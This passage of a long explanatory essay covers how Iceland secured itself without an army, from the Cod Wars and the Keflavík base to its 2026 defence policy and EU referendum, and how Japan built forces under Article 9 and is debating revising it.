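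Britain withdrew the warships in 1960, before a United Nations conference on the law of the sea that failed to agree on a common limit. In the settlement of March 1961, Britain stopped objecting to the twelve-mile zone, and Iceland let British trawlers fish in parts of the outer six miles for three years. Iceland also promised six months' notice of any further extension and agreed that either side could refer a dispute over it to the International Court of Justice.

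The second dispute was more dangerous for NATO. A coalition that took office in 1971 promised to extend the fishing limit to fifty miles and end the American military presence. The new limit took effect on 1 September 1972. Icelandic patrol ships now towed a device that cut the steel cables holding a trawler's net, so they could ruin a trawler's fishing trip without boarding it. Britain sent frigates back in May 1973. A week later the patrol ship *Ægir* fired shells into the trawler *Everton*, whose crew kept it afloat. In August an Icelandic engineer died of electrocution while repairing damage from a collision with a frigate.

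In June 1973, Iceland formally asked for a review of the 1951 defence agreement, the first step towards ending it. In September it threatened to break off diplomatic relations with Britain unless the warships left. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, mediated, and the British prime minister, Edward Heath, withdrew the frigates in early October. In November, Britain agreed to limit its catch to about 130,000 tonnes a year for two years.

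Britain had the stronger legal case under the 1961 settlement, which allowed it to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. When it did, Iceland denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* judgment of July 1974, the court held by ten votes to four that Iceland could not exclude British vessels on its own authority. Unlike Costa Rica, which obtained its strip of wetland through the same court, Iceland got its fishing grounds by ignoring the ruling.

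The threat to the base was real, but it met opposition. In early 1974 a campaign to keep the Americans collected 55,522 signatures, equal to about a quarter of the population. The governing coalition fell that year, and the next government kept the base.

This friendlier government nevertheless fought the third and roughest Cod War. Iceland extended its fishing limit to 200 miles on 15 October 1975, and the two-year agreement ran out a month later. Britain deployed twenty-two frigates in rotation against Iceland's six ships, two of which were converted trawlers. The two sides rammed each other dozens of times. Iceland asked the United States for fast gunboats and, when refused, asked about Soviet warships. It broke off relations with Britain in February 1976, and pressure grew within Iceland to close Keflavík.

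The United States and other allies pressed Britain and Iceland to settle, and the two countries signed an agreement in Oslo in June. It allowed an average of 24 British trawlers a day to fish in the zone for another six months, after which Britain had no right to fish there. Anthony Crosland, the foreign secretary who signed for Britain, was also the member of parliament for Grimsby, one of the ports that lost most from the agreement.

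Iceland got almost everything it asked for in all three fishing disputes with Britain, even though it had only a coast guard to face the British navy. The main reason was the air base at Keflavík, from which American aircraft tracked Soviet submarines passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on their way to the Atlantic. Britain needed that surveillance as much as the United States did, so losing the base could have hurt it more than giving up the cod.

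Domestic opposition to the base made Iceland's threat believable. Even a government that wholly supported NATO could truthfully say that voters might force it to follow through. Sverrir Steinsson, in *The Cod Wars: A Re-analysis* (2016), stresses how strongly domestic politics pushed Icelandic leaders to escalate. That pressure may have left them little choice, but it also made their threat harder to dismiss as a bluff.

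The law of the sea was also shifting in Iceland's favor. By the mid-1970s many coastal states wanted 200-mile zones, and Britain claimed one itself from January 1977. Iceland might have won the last dispute a few years later even without cutting trawlers' nets.

These victories depended on Britain wanting to keep Iceland as an ally, so they do not show that a small civilian force can hold off a navy. The British frigates could easily have sunk the Icelandic patrol ships, and the same tactics would have been suicidal against the Soviet Union.

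### The withdrawal of 2006

Iceland's bargaining power declined when the Cold War ended and there were fewer Soviet submarines to track. The United States cut its fighters at Keflavík to four during the 1990s. The Icelandic government considered four the minimum. It wanted fighters permanently stationed in the country, as well as the American rescue helicopters, which also saved Icelandic sailors.

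In 2003 the United States told Iceland that it planned to remove its last four fighters from Keflavík. The prime minister, Davíð Oddsson, replied that Iceland would end the defence agreement if the fighters left, and President Bush put the decision on hold. Iceland had also joined the list of countries supporting the invasion of Iraq that spring. Critics thought it had done so partly to keep the Americans at Keflavík.

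The reprieve lasted less than three years. The two governments were still discussing how to share the costs when an American official, Nicholas Burns, telephoned Iceland's foreign minister on 15 March 2006. Burns said that the fighters and most of the roughly 1,200 American service personnel would leave by the end of September, and they did. Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir write that the decision was unilateral and greatly surprised the Icelandic authorities. The timing probably did surprise them, but the plan itself could hardly have, because Iceland had fought it off in 2003.

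Iceland could not gain leverage by threatening to close the base, because the United States wanted to close it, and the 1951 agreement gave Iceland no right to demand troops. Iceland also lost what strategists call a tripwire force, meaning guarantor troops stationed where an attack would hit them, which makes a response more likely. In a joint understanding that October, the United States repeated that it would defend Iceland, now with forces it would send from elsewhere in a crisis.

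Iceland kept the agreement and also made arrangements with other NATO members, starting with Norway and Denmark in April 2007. NATO then organised air policing, and France sent the first fighters in May 2008. Allies take turns basing a few aircraft at Keflavík, usually for several weeks at a time and about three times a year. Icelanders run the radar system all year, but for much of the year there are no fighters on the island.

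Britain was due to take its turn in December 2008. In October, Iceland's banks collapsed, and the British government used anti-terrorism legislation to freeze the assets of one of them, Landsbanki, to protect British depositors. Many Icelanders were furious, and because the arrangement relied on volunteers, the dispute was enough to stop the deployment.

The withdrawal also forced Iceland to think about defence for itself. Its first general risk assessment, completed in 2009, found no direct military threat in the short or medium term and covered fourteen other kinds of risk, including pandemics, financial security and road safety. The Althing did not adopt a national security policy based on it until 2016. Iceland was not attacked in the years without a base, which suggests that it had overestimated its need for fighter jets in peacetime, although those years were fairly calm and the United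 States had stayed in NATO.

American forces returned as Russian submarines became more active in the mid-2010s. Patrol aircraft now visit Keflavík regularly, and American bombers have operated from there. Since 2017, NATO members have paid for most of the new construction, with Iceland contributing. The work includes a 390-metre berthing area and an oil depot. Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir report that overnight stays by allied personnel rose by about 158 per cent from 2017 to 2023. The United States still has no permanent base in the country, according to The News International's *Rubio highlights Iceland’s key role as security threats intensify* (2026). Iceland's defence seems to depend more on American interest in the North Atlantic than on Iceland's own wishes.

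### Small states and "shelter"

Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, has built a general theory partly on this history. The theory, set out at length in *Small States and Shelter Theory* (2018), holds that small states have weaknesses they cannot fix on their own and therefore need "shelter" from larger states or international organisations. Political shelter means diplomatic and military support. Economic shelter includes loans, market access and help with a currency. Societal shelter is the flow of people, ideas and education that keeps a small society from stagnating.

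Shelter is supposed to lower the risk of a crisis, reduce the damage when one comes and help with the recovery. In return, the protector may demand influence over the small state's policies. The theory is therefore broader than ordinary accounts of alliances, in which states join forces mainly to balance a military threat. Alyson Bailes, Bradley Thayer and Thorhallsson argue in *Alliance Theory and Alliance "Shelter"* (2016) that these accounts miss why small states want protectors, because so many of the reasons are domestic and economic.

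On this view, the United States sheltered Iceland from 1941 to 2006 by providing defence, aid and markets, and by putting pressure on Britain during the Cod Wars. The 2008 crash then showed the consequences of losing that shelter. That September, the US Federal Reserve offered emergency dollar credit lines to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but not to Iceland's. Two weeks later the Icelandic banking system failed. Iceland eventually borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours.

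The account fits the 2008 crisis well, but the recovery less well. Iceland had its own currency, which fell sharply and made its exports cheaper. A country in the euro could not have let its currency fall this way. Iceland could also impose capital controls and let its banks fail. The lack of shelter almost certainly made the crash worse, but it also left Iceland with tools that helped it recover.

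A more basic disagreement is about how weak small states are. Tom Long, in *Small States, Great Power?* (2017), objects to defining them by what they lack. He describes several sources of power they can use, including a particular asset, such as a location or a resource, and a relationship with a large state that they can persuade to act on their behalf. Iceland had the first kind in Keflavík and used the second when it got Washington to press London. For much of the Cold War, Iceland bargained hard with its protectors and often won, although the word "shelter" makes it sound as if it was hiding.

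The theory is also hard to test. Almost any useful link with a larger country can count as shelter, and when a small state does badly, it is easy to conclude afterwards that it had too little. James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) offers a narrower explanation of alliances between strong and weak states, in which the weak partner gives up some freedom of action in exchange for security. This fits the 1951 defence agreement fairly well but the Cod Wars less well, because Iceland kept the security and gained control over its waters.

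The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the protector's need for the small state can change. Iceland could bargain while the base at Keflavík mattered to the United States, but in 2006 it had little to offer in return for the shelter it still needed just as much.

### A defence policy without an army

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 briefly revived the idea of an Icelandic army, and American threats over Greenland revived it again in 2025. A few academics and former diplomats support it. Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir find that the consensus is still against an army and think one is unlikely any time soon. The foreign minister in 2022 ruled one out even if defence spending rose. More Icelanders now tell pollsters that NATO membership keeps them safe. In earlier surveys, respondents gave more weight to the country's small size and lack of a military.

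Iceland has also become less strict about weapons. It still has no army, but it has contributed to a Czech-led fund that buys arms for Ukraine. President Halla Tómasdóttir criticised this during her 2024 election campaign and afterwards, arguing that Iceland should promote peace and not buy weapons. The political leadership did not support her.

The Althing approved Iceland's first formal defence and security policy on 3 February 2026. The *Parliamentary Resolution on a Defence and Security Policy* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026) states that the policy aims to protect the country's independence, territory, government and critical infrastructure against military threats. A parliamentary consultative panel had laid the groundwork in September 2025, treating the absence of standing forces as a fundamental premise. It recommended more allied exercises in Iceland, infrastructure that both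 civilians and the military can use, and closer ties with the Nordic and Baltic states, Britain, France, Germany, Poland and Canada. It also recommended reviewing the 2008 Defence Act to make clearer who is responsible for which decisions.

Iceland aims to raise defence-related spending to 1.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, but the money will not pay for soldiers. At a press conference in Reykjavík in November 2025, which NATO published, the alliance's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said Iceland contributes air surveillance, facilities for visiting forces and civil preparedness, and called it "the eyes and ears for many of us". The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, said the security model had been working and needed strengthening, not changing. The arrangement suits both sides as long as allies value a well-run airfield and good radar more than a few hundred Icelandic troops, as they currently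 seem to.

The government has been looking for more security partners while keeping American protection. In October 2025, Iceland and Germany signed a non-binding letter of intent on defence cooperation that covers information sharing and responses to hybrid attacks. Iceland and the European Union had also planned a security and defence partnership, but they postponed the signing after the EU imposed tariffs that affected Iceland in late 2025. Iceland resumed work on the partnership in January 2026.

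Full EU membership would have been a much bigger step. Iceland applied in 2009 and suspended the talks in 2013. Ha and Melley (2026) report in *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* that the government brought forward a referendum on resuming the talks after President Trump, speaking about Greenland, mistakenly named Iceland four times. Supporters argued that European solidarity would protect Iceland if Trump ever threatened it as he had threatened Greenland. Opponents correctly answered that the EU is not a military alliance, but its treaty does oblige members to aid one another against armed aggression.

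On 29 August 2026 voters rejected the talks by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. Turnout was 82.5 per cent, the highest in any Icelandic vote since 2009, according to Xinhua's *Icelanders vote against resuming EU accession talks* (2026). Reykjavík was the only area with a majority in favour. Euronews' *Iceland’s 'no' vote deals a blow to Brussels’ security pitch* (2026) treats the result as a setback for the hope that fear would draw rich neighbours into the EU. But the vote is weak evidence of whether Icelanders trust the United States, because fishing dominated the campaign. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Iceland rejects EU-accession talks in close-fought referendum*, voters sided with those who thought the fishing waters were too important to risk. Frostadóttir concluded that people were content with the existing trade agreement with the EU, as The News International's *Iceland rejects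 EU push despite Trump’s Greenland threats and Arctic tensions* (2026) reports.

The result fits poorly with shelter theory, which suggests that a small state that doubts its main protector will welcome another. Thorhallsson could reply that Iceland already gets much of the EU's economic shelter without being a member. Even so, a narrow majority judged that the extra protection was not worth the risk to the fisheries that Iceland had fought Britain over.

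During the referendum campaign, American forces were at Keflavík for Northern Viking, an exercise that marked the 75th anniversary of the 1951 agreement. In a statement carried in Seapower Magazine's *Exercise Northern Viking 2026 Marks 75 Years of U.S.-Iceland Defense Cooperation* (2026), Vice Admiral J. T. Anderson, commander of the US Sixth Fleet, praised the "unbreakable bond" between the two countries and looked forward to European allies taking over "primary responsibility" for defence in Europe. Iceland would need the partners it has been courting if that happened.

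American interest in Iceland itself soon became the more immediate worry. In September Trump posted a map showing North America, Greenland and Iceland in the colours of the American flag. The foreign minister, Thorgerdur Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, summoned the American ambassador, Billy Long, and called the post unacceptable, according to AsiaOne's *Rubio begins three-nation NATO tour in Iceland* (2026). Long had already apologised for joking that Iceland would become the 52nd state with himself as governor.

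Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited Reykjavík on 6 October and tried to convince Icelanders that the administration had no designs on their country, as PBS News' *Cold War memories stir Rubio in Iceland as he champions diplomacy* (2026) reports. He also said that any increase in the American military presence would need Iceland's consent, according to Iceland Review's *Rubio Says US Military Expansion Requires Iceland’s Consent* (2026). The 1951 agreement already requires that consent, so Rubio conceded nothing new. But Britain landed troops in 1940 after Iceland had said no, and Iceland still lacks the military means to enforce a refusal.

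## Japan: an army forbidden by the constitution and rebuilt under another name

After Japan lost the Second World War, the Allies forced it to give up its army. On 16 October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, announced that Japan's armed forces no longer existed. In 1946 his staff drafted the constitutional ban. By 1950 the Americans wanted Japan to have soldiers again, and for most of the time since, they have wanted it to have more. Japan has built a large modern military without amending the ban.

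### Two paragraphs and a disputed author

Article 9 has two paragraphs. In the official translation, *The Constitution of Japan* from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the first renounces war "as a sovereign right of the nation" and "the threat or use of ...". The second permanently bans armed forces and other "war potential". It also denies the state the right of belligerency, roughly the legal rights of a country at war, such as the right to occupy enemy territory.

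In his instructions to his staff, MacArthur had wanted a stricter ban, under which Japan would renounce war "even for preserving its own security" (National Diet Library, *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander*). According to the library's *Topic 2 Renunciation of War*, the drafters dropped that phrase because it would have denied Japan a right of self-defence that international law allows.

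In the Diet, Japan's parliament, a committee under Hitoshi Ashida then added the words "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the start of the second paragraph. This could be read to mean that Japan gave up forces only for the purposes ruled out in the first paragraph and could keep them for defence. The Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body overseeing the occupation, noticed this and insisted on a clause requiring all cabinet ministers to be civilians. The Japanese government did not rely on Ashida's wording. It held that the first paragraph permitted a war of self-defence but that the second made one impossible, since Japan would have nothing to fight it with.

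Nobody had worked out what would protect Japan without armed forces. MacArthur's public announcement, also in the National Diet Library, left the country's "future security and very survival" to the good faith of other peoples. Hirayama argues in *Pacifism in the Constitution of Japan and Strategies of National Security* that the ban on forces presupposed a fully effective system of collective security, in which states act together against any aggressor, and that the Cold War removed this condition. Article 9 states no such condition, though Hirayama may well be describing what people hoped in 1946. If the ban had depended on the United Nations working, it would have lapsed almost immediately.

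The authorship of Article 9 is still disputed. MacArthur attributed the idea to the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, who supposedly raised it at a meeting on 24 January 1946. Shigeru Yoshida, then foreign minister, said it came entirely from MacArthur. Country Studies notes that some historians credit MacArthur's associate Charles Kades, who admired the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact against war. Downey's *Japan's Peacemaker* presents the peace historian Klaus Schlichtmann's case for Shidehara, who had been a pacifist foreign minister in the 1920s.

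*Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?*, an article by a biographer of the diplomat Toshio Shiratori, traces the idea to another, stranger source, a letter Shiratori wrote in prison in December 1945 while awaiting trial as a war criminal. The letter proposed that the constitution include a promise by the emperor never to make his subjects fight a war. It reached MacArthur's headquarters by 20 January, and the biographer thinks Shidehara had probably read it.

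The case that Shidehara proposed renouncing war has a serious weakness. On 8 February his government gave the Americans a constitutional outline that still provided for a military. Later that month, when MacArthur told him that Japan should show moral leadership by renouncing war, Shidehara answered that other countries might not follow, which would be an odd objection if the idea had been his. MacArthur also had a motive for crediting Shidehara, because by the time he told the story in public, the United States wanted Japan to rearm.

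Whoever thought of Article 9, Japan could hardly refuse it. Courtney Whitney, who supervised the drafting, warned the government that if it rejected the draft constitution, it would be hard to guarantee the safety of the emperor, whom several Allied powers wanted to put on trial. Critics of Article 9 still cite this pressure as a reason to rewrite it. But the Diet debated and amended the draft, and voters have had nearly eighty years to elect a parliament that would replace it.

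### A police reserve and a one-sided treaty

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the American troops who garrisoned Japan began leaving for the war. On 8 July MacArthur told Yoshida, by now prime minister, to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. The Shingetsu News Agency's *Shigeru Yoshida and the Conservative Client State* (2024) says the reserve trained and equipped itself as light infantry and had light tanks, which the Japanese called "special vehicles". Some lower-ranking officers of the old Imperial Army helped to train it. The occupier had thus started to rebuild the army it had banned. Japan was not yet sovereign, so Yoshida could not refuse the police reserve, just as Shidehara could not have refused the constitution.

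On 8 September 1951, Japan signed a peace treaty and a security treaty with the United States. The *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, gave the United States the right to keep land, air and sea forces in and around Japan. It provided that those forces "may be utilized" to defend Japan against outside attack, but did not oblige the United States to use them. They could also be used for peace and security in the Far East, and to help put down large riots in Japan if the Japanese government asked and an outside power was behind them.

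The preamble, in the text held by "The World and Japan" Database, called the treaty a "provisional arrangement" and recorded that the United States expected Japan to "increasingly assume responsibility for its own defense". Japan could not offer bases to any third country without American consent. It also had no right to withdraw, because the treaty would expire only when both governments thought something else could keep the peace in the area.

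Japan had no security guarantee. The American troops there served as a tripwire force, but the United States had not promised to keep them in place or to send more. American negotiators said they could commit further only when Japan could contribute forces of its own. Because Japan had held back from rearming, it lacked a firm promise when it was least able to defend itself.

### Yoshida's policy

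Yoshida accepted these terms and resisted pressure to rearm quickly. According to the Tokyo Foundation, Japanese historians in the 1960s tended to describe the 1951 talks as a battle of wills between him and John Foster Dulles, the American negotiator, who wanted wholesale rearmament. Later accounts have varied with the politics of the time.

Scholars came to call the result the Yoshida Doctrine. Sugiyama (2016) gives the political scientist Masataka Kosaka's definition, under which Japan relies on the American alliance for its security, keeps its own capacity for self-defence low, and spends what it saves on becoming a trading nation. The name dates from 1977, long after Yoshida had left office. Hoshiro (2022), in *Deconstructing the 'Yoshida Doctrine'*, argues that researchers built the concept in the 1980s to justify Japanese foreign policy, and that the label should be abandoned.

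Yoshida does not seem to have meant Japan's dependence on the United States to be permanent. In the 1951 speech that *Remembering 1951* reproduces, he called Japan "unarmed and defenceless" and said that it must eventually take full responsibility for safeguarding its own independence. The Diplomat (2023) also reports that he saw the dependence as temporary. It presents his policy as the product of limited choices, since he doubted that the country could tolerate remilitarisation six years after a total war. His successors kept the policy because voters disliked rearmament, the economy was growing, and the Americans had their bases.

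### Forces that are not "war potential"

Japan reorganised the police reserve as the National Safety Force in 1952, but its legal task was still to keep internal order. In 1953 Yoshida and the leader of the other main conservative party agreed to rename it the Self-Defense Force and to build it up against foreign attack, while American garrisons gradually shrank. Time's *Japan Self Defense Force* reported that neither party had dared to do this alone because women voters strongly opposed rearmament. The United States was also pressing Japan to rearm, and an aid agreement of March 1954 tied American weapons to a Japanese commitment to strengthen the country's defences. In June the upper house of the Diet passed a resolution against ever sending the new forces abroad, and the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) were established in July.

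Government lawyers now had to explain why an organisation with soldiers, warships and aircraft was not the "war potential" that Article 9 forbids. In 1952 they had defined the term as the capacity to fight a modern war, which Japan's forces lacked. This became less convincing as the equipment improved. From December 1954 the government argued instead that every state has a right to defend itself, that Article 9 does not take that right away, and that the right would be meaningless without some means of exercising it. By 1972 its settled position was that Japan may have the "minimum necessary" force for self-defence, and that only what exceeds this minimum counts as war potential.

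This limit can change, because the minimum force Japan needs to defend itself depends on what weapons other countries have. If China builds more missiles, Japan may need more too. But for decades the same reading of the constitution also prohibited some things outright. Japan could not own weapons suited only to destroying other countries, such as intercontinental missiles, or send troops abroad to fight. It also could not exercise collective self-defence, which means using force to help an ally under attack when Japan itself is not.

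In July 1957 protesters against the extension of an American air base at Sunagawa, outside Tokyo, broke through the fence, and prosecutors charged seven of them. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in March 1959, ruling that the American forces in Japan were "war potential", which Article 9 of the constitution bans. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the ruling that December. It held that Article 9 leaves Japan the right to defend itself and that the ban covers only forces under Japan's own command. It added that courts cannot review a treaty as politically important as the security treaty with the United States unless it is clearly unconstitutional.

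American documents that became public decades later show that the U.S. ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, the general's nephew, urged the Japanese foreign minister to appeal the Sunagawa case directly to the Supreme Court and discussed the pending case with the chief justice. The court never decided whether the SDF was constitutional. After the Sunagawa ruling, the limits on Japan's forces depended mostly on the government's own lawyers and on what politicians thought voters would accept.

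### The treaty of 1960

The 1951 treaty had few supporters in Japan. The left objected to the bases, and conservatives such as Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi objected to its unequal terms. Pressure to revise it therefore came mainly from Japan, although the Americans had expected a revision from the beginning. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security with Japan* (1960), Secretary of State Christian Herter told senators that the old treaty "imposed no treaty obligation upon us to assist in Japan's defense".

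The 1960 treaty committed the United States to defend Japan. It also brought a duty to consult Japan before certain uses of the bases, and it let either side leave after ten years. It dropped the clause on putting down riots and the American veto over bases for other countries. President Eisenhower assured Kishi that the United States had no intention of acting against Japan's wishes on matters requiring consultation. This came close to giving Japan the veto that the text withheld, but it was only one president's assurance.

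The revised treaty gave Japan much better terms, but it set off some of the largest protests in the country's history. Opponents feared that it would tie Japan more closely to American wars. Socialist members of the Diet shut the speaker in his office for six hours, until police carried them out. The lower house then approved the treaty early on 20 May, while the opposition boycotted the vote and about 25 members of Kishi's party abstained. On 26 May, by police estimates, 62,000 people demonstrated in Tokyo and about 202,000 across the country.

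Herter told the senators that there were no reports of spontaneous public participation. This soon looked complacent. A student, Michiko Kanba, died in a clash outside the Diet on 15 June, Eisenhower's planned visit was called off, and Kishi announced his resignation on the day the treaty took effect. Kishi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had called for constitutional revision since its founding in 1955, but for a long time afterwards its leaders preferred to talk about economic growth.

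### From a spending cap to long-range missiles

Domestic politics sometimes tightened the restraint. In November 1976 the cabinet of Takeo Miki decided that defence spending should not, for the time being, exceed 1 per cent of gross national product, a measure close to GDP. Article 9 sets no such limit. Asia Times lists the cap among several restraints that Japan imposed on itself to carry out Yoshida's policy. The cap reassured voters and neighbouring countries while relations between the superpowers were relatively relaxed, and it required little sacrifice because spending was already below 1 per cent.

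The United States wanted Japan to spend more on defence, especially once the Soviet Union had built up its Pacific fleet. Yasuhiro Nakasone, a prime minister who agreed with the Americans, abandoned the cap for the 1987 budget, which set defence spending at 1.004 per cent of GNP. Although American pressure had ended the cap, spending stayed near the old limit for more than thirty years, evidently because Japanese governments did not want a much larger military.

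After the 1991 Gulf War, American critics complained that Japan had sent money but no troops. In 1992 Japan began taking part in United Nations peacekeeping, which the Takshashila Institution's *Journey of Japan's Defence Transformation* (2026) lists among the activities that tested the boundaries of Article 9. Public acceptance grew unevenly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Japan's 2026 Election* (2026) reports that protesters gathered when minesweepers left for the Gulf, while supporters saw off the engineers who went to Cambodia. The 2004 deployment to Iraq drew fierce criticism even though its mission was humanitarian.

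Shinzo Abe, prime minister from 2012 to 2020, made the largest change to the reading of Article 9 since 1954. On 1 July 2014 his cabinet decided that the "minimum necessary" force could include some collective self-defence. Japan may use such force only if an attack on a country with close ties to it threatens Japan's own survival and its people's basic rights, there is no other suitable way to deal with the attack, and Japan uses no more force than necessary. Laws passed in September 2015 put this decision into effect. *Japan's security policy under Prime Minister Takaichi* (Gaens, 2026) explains that Japan could now in principle help allies in a conflict at sea or shoot down missiles aimed at the United States.

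The government cited the Sunagawa ruling, although that case concerned American troops in Japan, not Japanese troops helping Americans. Three constitutional scholars, one of them invited by the LDP, told a Diet committee in June 2015 that the bills were unconstitutional. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated. The conditions are strict partly because of Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots that governed with the LDP from 1999 to 2025. The University of Navarra's *Komeito's exit and the future of Japanese pacifism* (2026) credits the party with slowing and limiting changes that it could not stop.

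Hughes, a specialist in Japanese security policy, attributes Abe's decision to a mix of new threats, domestic upheaval and a revival of ideology. The United States had wanted a more active ally for years, and China had been pressing its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. Earlier prime ministers had faced similar pressure without changing the interpretation of the constitution, so Abe's own convictions were probably decisive. He also argued that the United States might abandon the alliance if Japanese forces stood by while someone attacked American ships nearby.

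In December 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced that security spending would rise from slightly over 1 per cent of GDP to 2 per cent, and that Japan would acquire missiles able to hit bases in an enemy's territory, which the government calls counterstrike capability. The missiles required no new interpretation of the constitution, because the government had already stated in 1956 that striking missile bases could count as self-defence if there was no other way to stop an attack. The threat, or at least how people saw it, had changed. North Korea had been testing missiles, China's navy had grown enormously, and Russia had invaded Ukraine that February. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that nobody demonstrated this time, and that the Diet argued mostly about how to pay.

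### Did Article 9 keep Japan out of America's wars?

Defenders of Article 9 often claim that it kept Japan from being drawn into its ally's wars. Japan Press Weekly's *PM Takaichi aims to revise Article 9* (2026), which carries an editorial from the Communist Party's newspaper, quotes an estimate by Koichi Kato, a former LDP secretary general. Kato thought that without Article 9 Japan would have fought under American command in Korea and Vietnam and lost about 10,000 soldiers in each war.

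The claim about Korea is weak. Japan was under occupation for most of that war, and the Americans had dissolved its army, so it had none to send. The South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, would hardly have welcomed troops from the country that had ruled Korea until 1945. Japan did still take part. In autumn 1950, Japanese minesweepers cleared mines off the Korean coast on American orders, and one crewman died when his vessel hit a mine. The editorial is therefore wrong to say that Japan has suffered no casualties thanks to Article 9. Japan also supplied facilities and services to the forces in Korea, and the United States asked it to continue doing so after independence, in notes exchanged with the 1951 treaty.

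The Vietnam War is better evidence of Article 9's effect, because Japan was by then sovereign and had a capable military, and Washington was looking for allies to send troops. South Korea, which also depended on American protection, sent about 320,000 soldiers over the course of the war and lost around 5,000, while Japan sent none. But Britain also refused to send troops, and it had no pacifist clause, so an ally could stay out without one. Article 9 probably made it easier for Japan's government to refuse Washington and to resist Japanese conservatives who might have wanted to agree.

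Article 9 limits Japan's own forces but not the American forces based there, so it did not prevent the use of Japanese territory in the Vietnam War. American ships and aircraft used bases in Japan throughout the war, and Okinawa was still under American rule. The United States had a duty to consult Japan before launching combat operations from these bases, but this had little effect because the two governments read it narrowly. It did not cover an aircraft that left Japan, stopped elsewhere and then flew on to bomb Vietnam.

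The most recent test of Article 9 came in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. President Trump called on Japan to send the SDF to the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. At their summit in Washington on 19 March, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi explained that Article 9 placed various constraints on Japan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Takaichi wants a military* (2026), Trump seemed to understand and did not complain. He told Fox News afterwards that Japan would support the United States "if necessary".

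The law was less clear than Takaichi's answer suggests. Abe had told the Diet in 2015 that clearing mines in the same strait might qualify as collective self-defence if a blockade threatened Japan's survival, though he later played the example down. Takaichi could have tried to argue that the conditions applied, but she had good reasons not to. A poll by the business newspaper Nikkei after the summit found 74 per cent against sending forces and 18 per cent in favour. By April opinion had softened. Financial News' *Japan Accelerates Toward a 'Country Able to Wage War'* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 955 voters in which 12 per cent would send ships for work such as mine clearance before the war ended, another 36 per cent would do so afterwards, and 45 per cent were opposed.

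Article 9 seems to have served here mainly as a polite excuse. It let Takaichi refuse Trump's demands without criticising his war, and it let Trump accept the refusal without losing face. The excuse is useful because a prime minister cannot change the constitution on her own. But each reinterpretation makes it less believable, since an ally that knows Japan reinterpreted Article 9 in 2014 to allow collective self-defence may ask it to go a little further.

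The 2015 laws have also created a risk. In November 2025 Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to fight alongside the United States. China responded by discouraging travel to Japan, blocking seafood imports and restricting exports of rare earths, metals that Japanese manufacturers need. Polls by three Japanese newspapers found that 55 or 56 per cent approved of her position. Even without these laws, Japan might well be drawn into a war over Taiwan because of the American bases on its territory. But Takaichi's remark, which Washington had not required, brought on the sanctions in peacetime.

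### The campaign to change the text

Takaichi wants to amend the constitution itself, which nobody has done since it took effect in 1947. In the election of 8 February 2026, the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house, enough to approve an amendment there without other parties' votes (Sakaiya 2026, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*). Komeito is no longer in the government to slow her down, and its replacement as the LDP's partner, the Japan Innovation Party (JIP), is keener on revision than the LDP is.

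The upper house is the main obstacle to amending the constitution. An amendment needs two-thirds of all members in each house, then a majority in a national referendum, and the governing parties lack even a simple majority in the upper house. The next upper-house election is in 2028, so until then they need opposition votes. Several opposition parties want to change the constitution, but in different ways. According to Adnkronos' *Road to Constitutional Revisions Emerging as Key Topic* (2026), one wants emergency clauses, another wants the people to write a new constitution, and a third wants to revise Article 9.

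The two governing parties also disagree about how to amend Article 9. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the LDP would keep both paragraphs and add a new article mentioning the SDF, while the JIP would delete the second paragraph and establish a "national defense force". Takaichi has said she would like a proposal in sight by the LDP's next convention, now due in February 2027. At the start of November, the Diet's commissions had made no notable progress towards drafting one and had spent more time on an emergency clause than on Article 9.

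A Kyodo News survey of 11 February found 81.1 per cent in favour of adding the SDF to Article 9 and 9.4 per cent against. The respondents were very probably the members just elected to the lower house, although The Standard presented the results as the view of Japanese respondents in general. The survey was dated three days after the election, and Kyodo approached 465 people, of whom 403 replied. The lower house has exactly 465 members (Pietrewicz, 2026, *The LDP Achieves a Historic Victory in Japan's General Election*).

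The public is much more divided. In a poll reported in June by Adnkronos' *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments* (2026), 42.2 per cent wanted to amend Article 9 and 38.6 per cent wanted to leave it alone. In the previous survey, opponents of amendment led by 40.5 to 36.2 per cent. Opinion has shifted towards revision, but a referendum on those numbers could go either way. In an April survey of 1,827 voters by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, 83 per cent said the constitution's pacifist premise was being shaken. Saying so did not necessarily mean objecting, since 81 per cent of Takaichi's supporters agreed. In the same survey, 84 per cent felt threatened by China's military power. Sakaiya finds that voters broadly support stronger defences but disagree with the LDP that the text needs to change.

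Japan has made many of its military changes without amending the constitution. By March 2026 it was already spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, ahead of Kishida's original schedule, according to the Washington Examiner. In April the government allowed exports of lethal weapons in principle, ending what remained of a policy that had once banned nearly all arms exports. Gaens explains that buyers must have an agreement with Japan and that countries at war are normally excluded. A new defence strategy is due by the end of the year, and Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy* reports that it may commit Japan to working with the United States to build up the ability to block an adversary's aggression.

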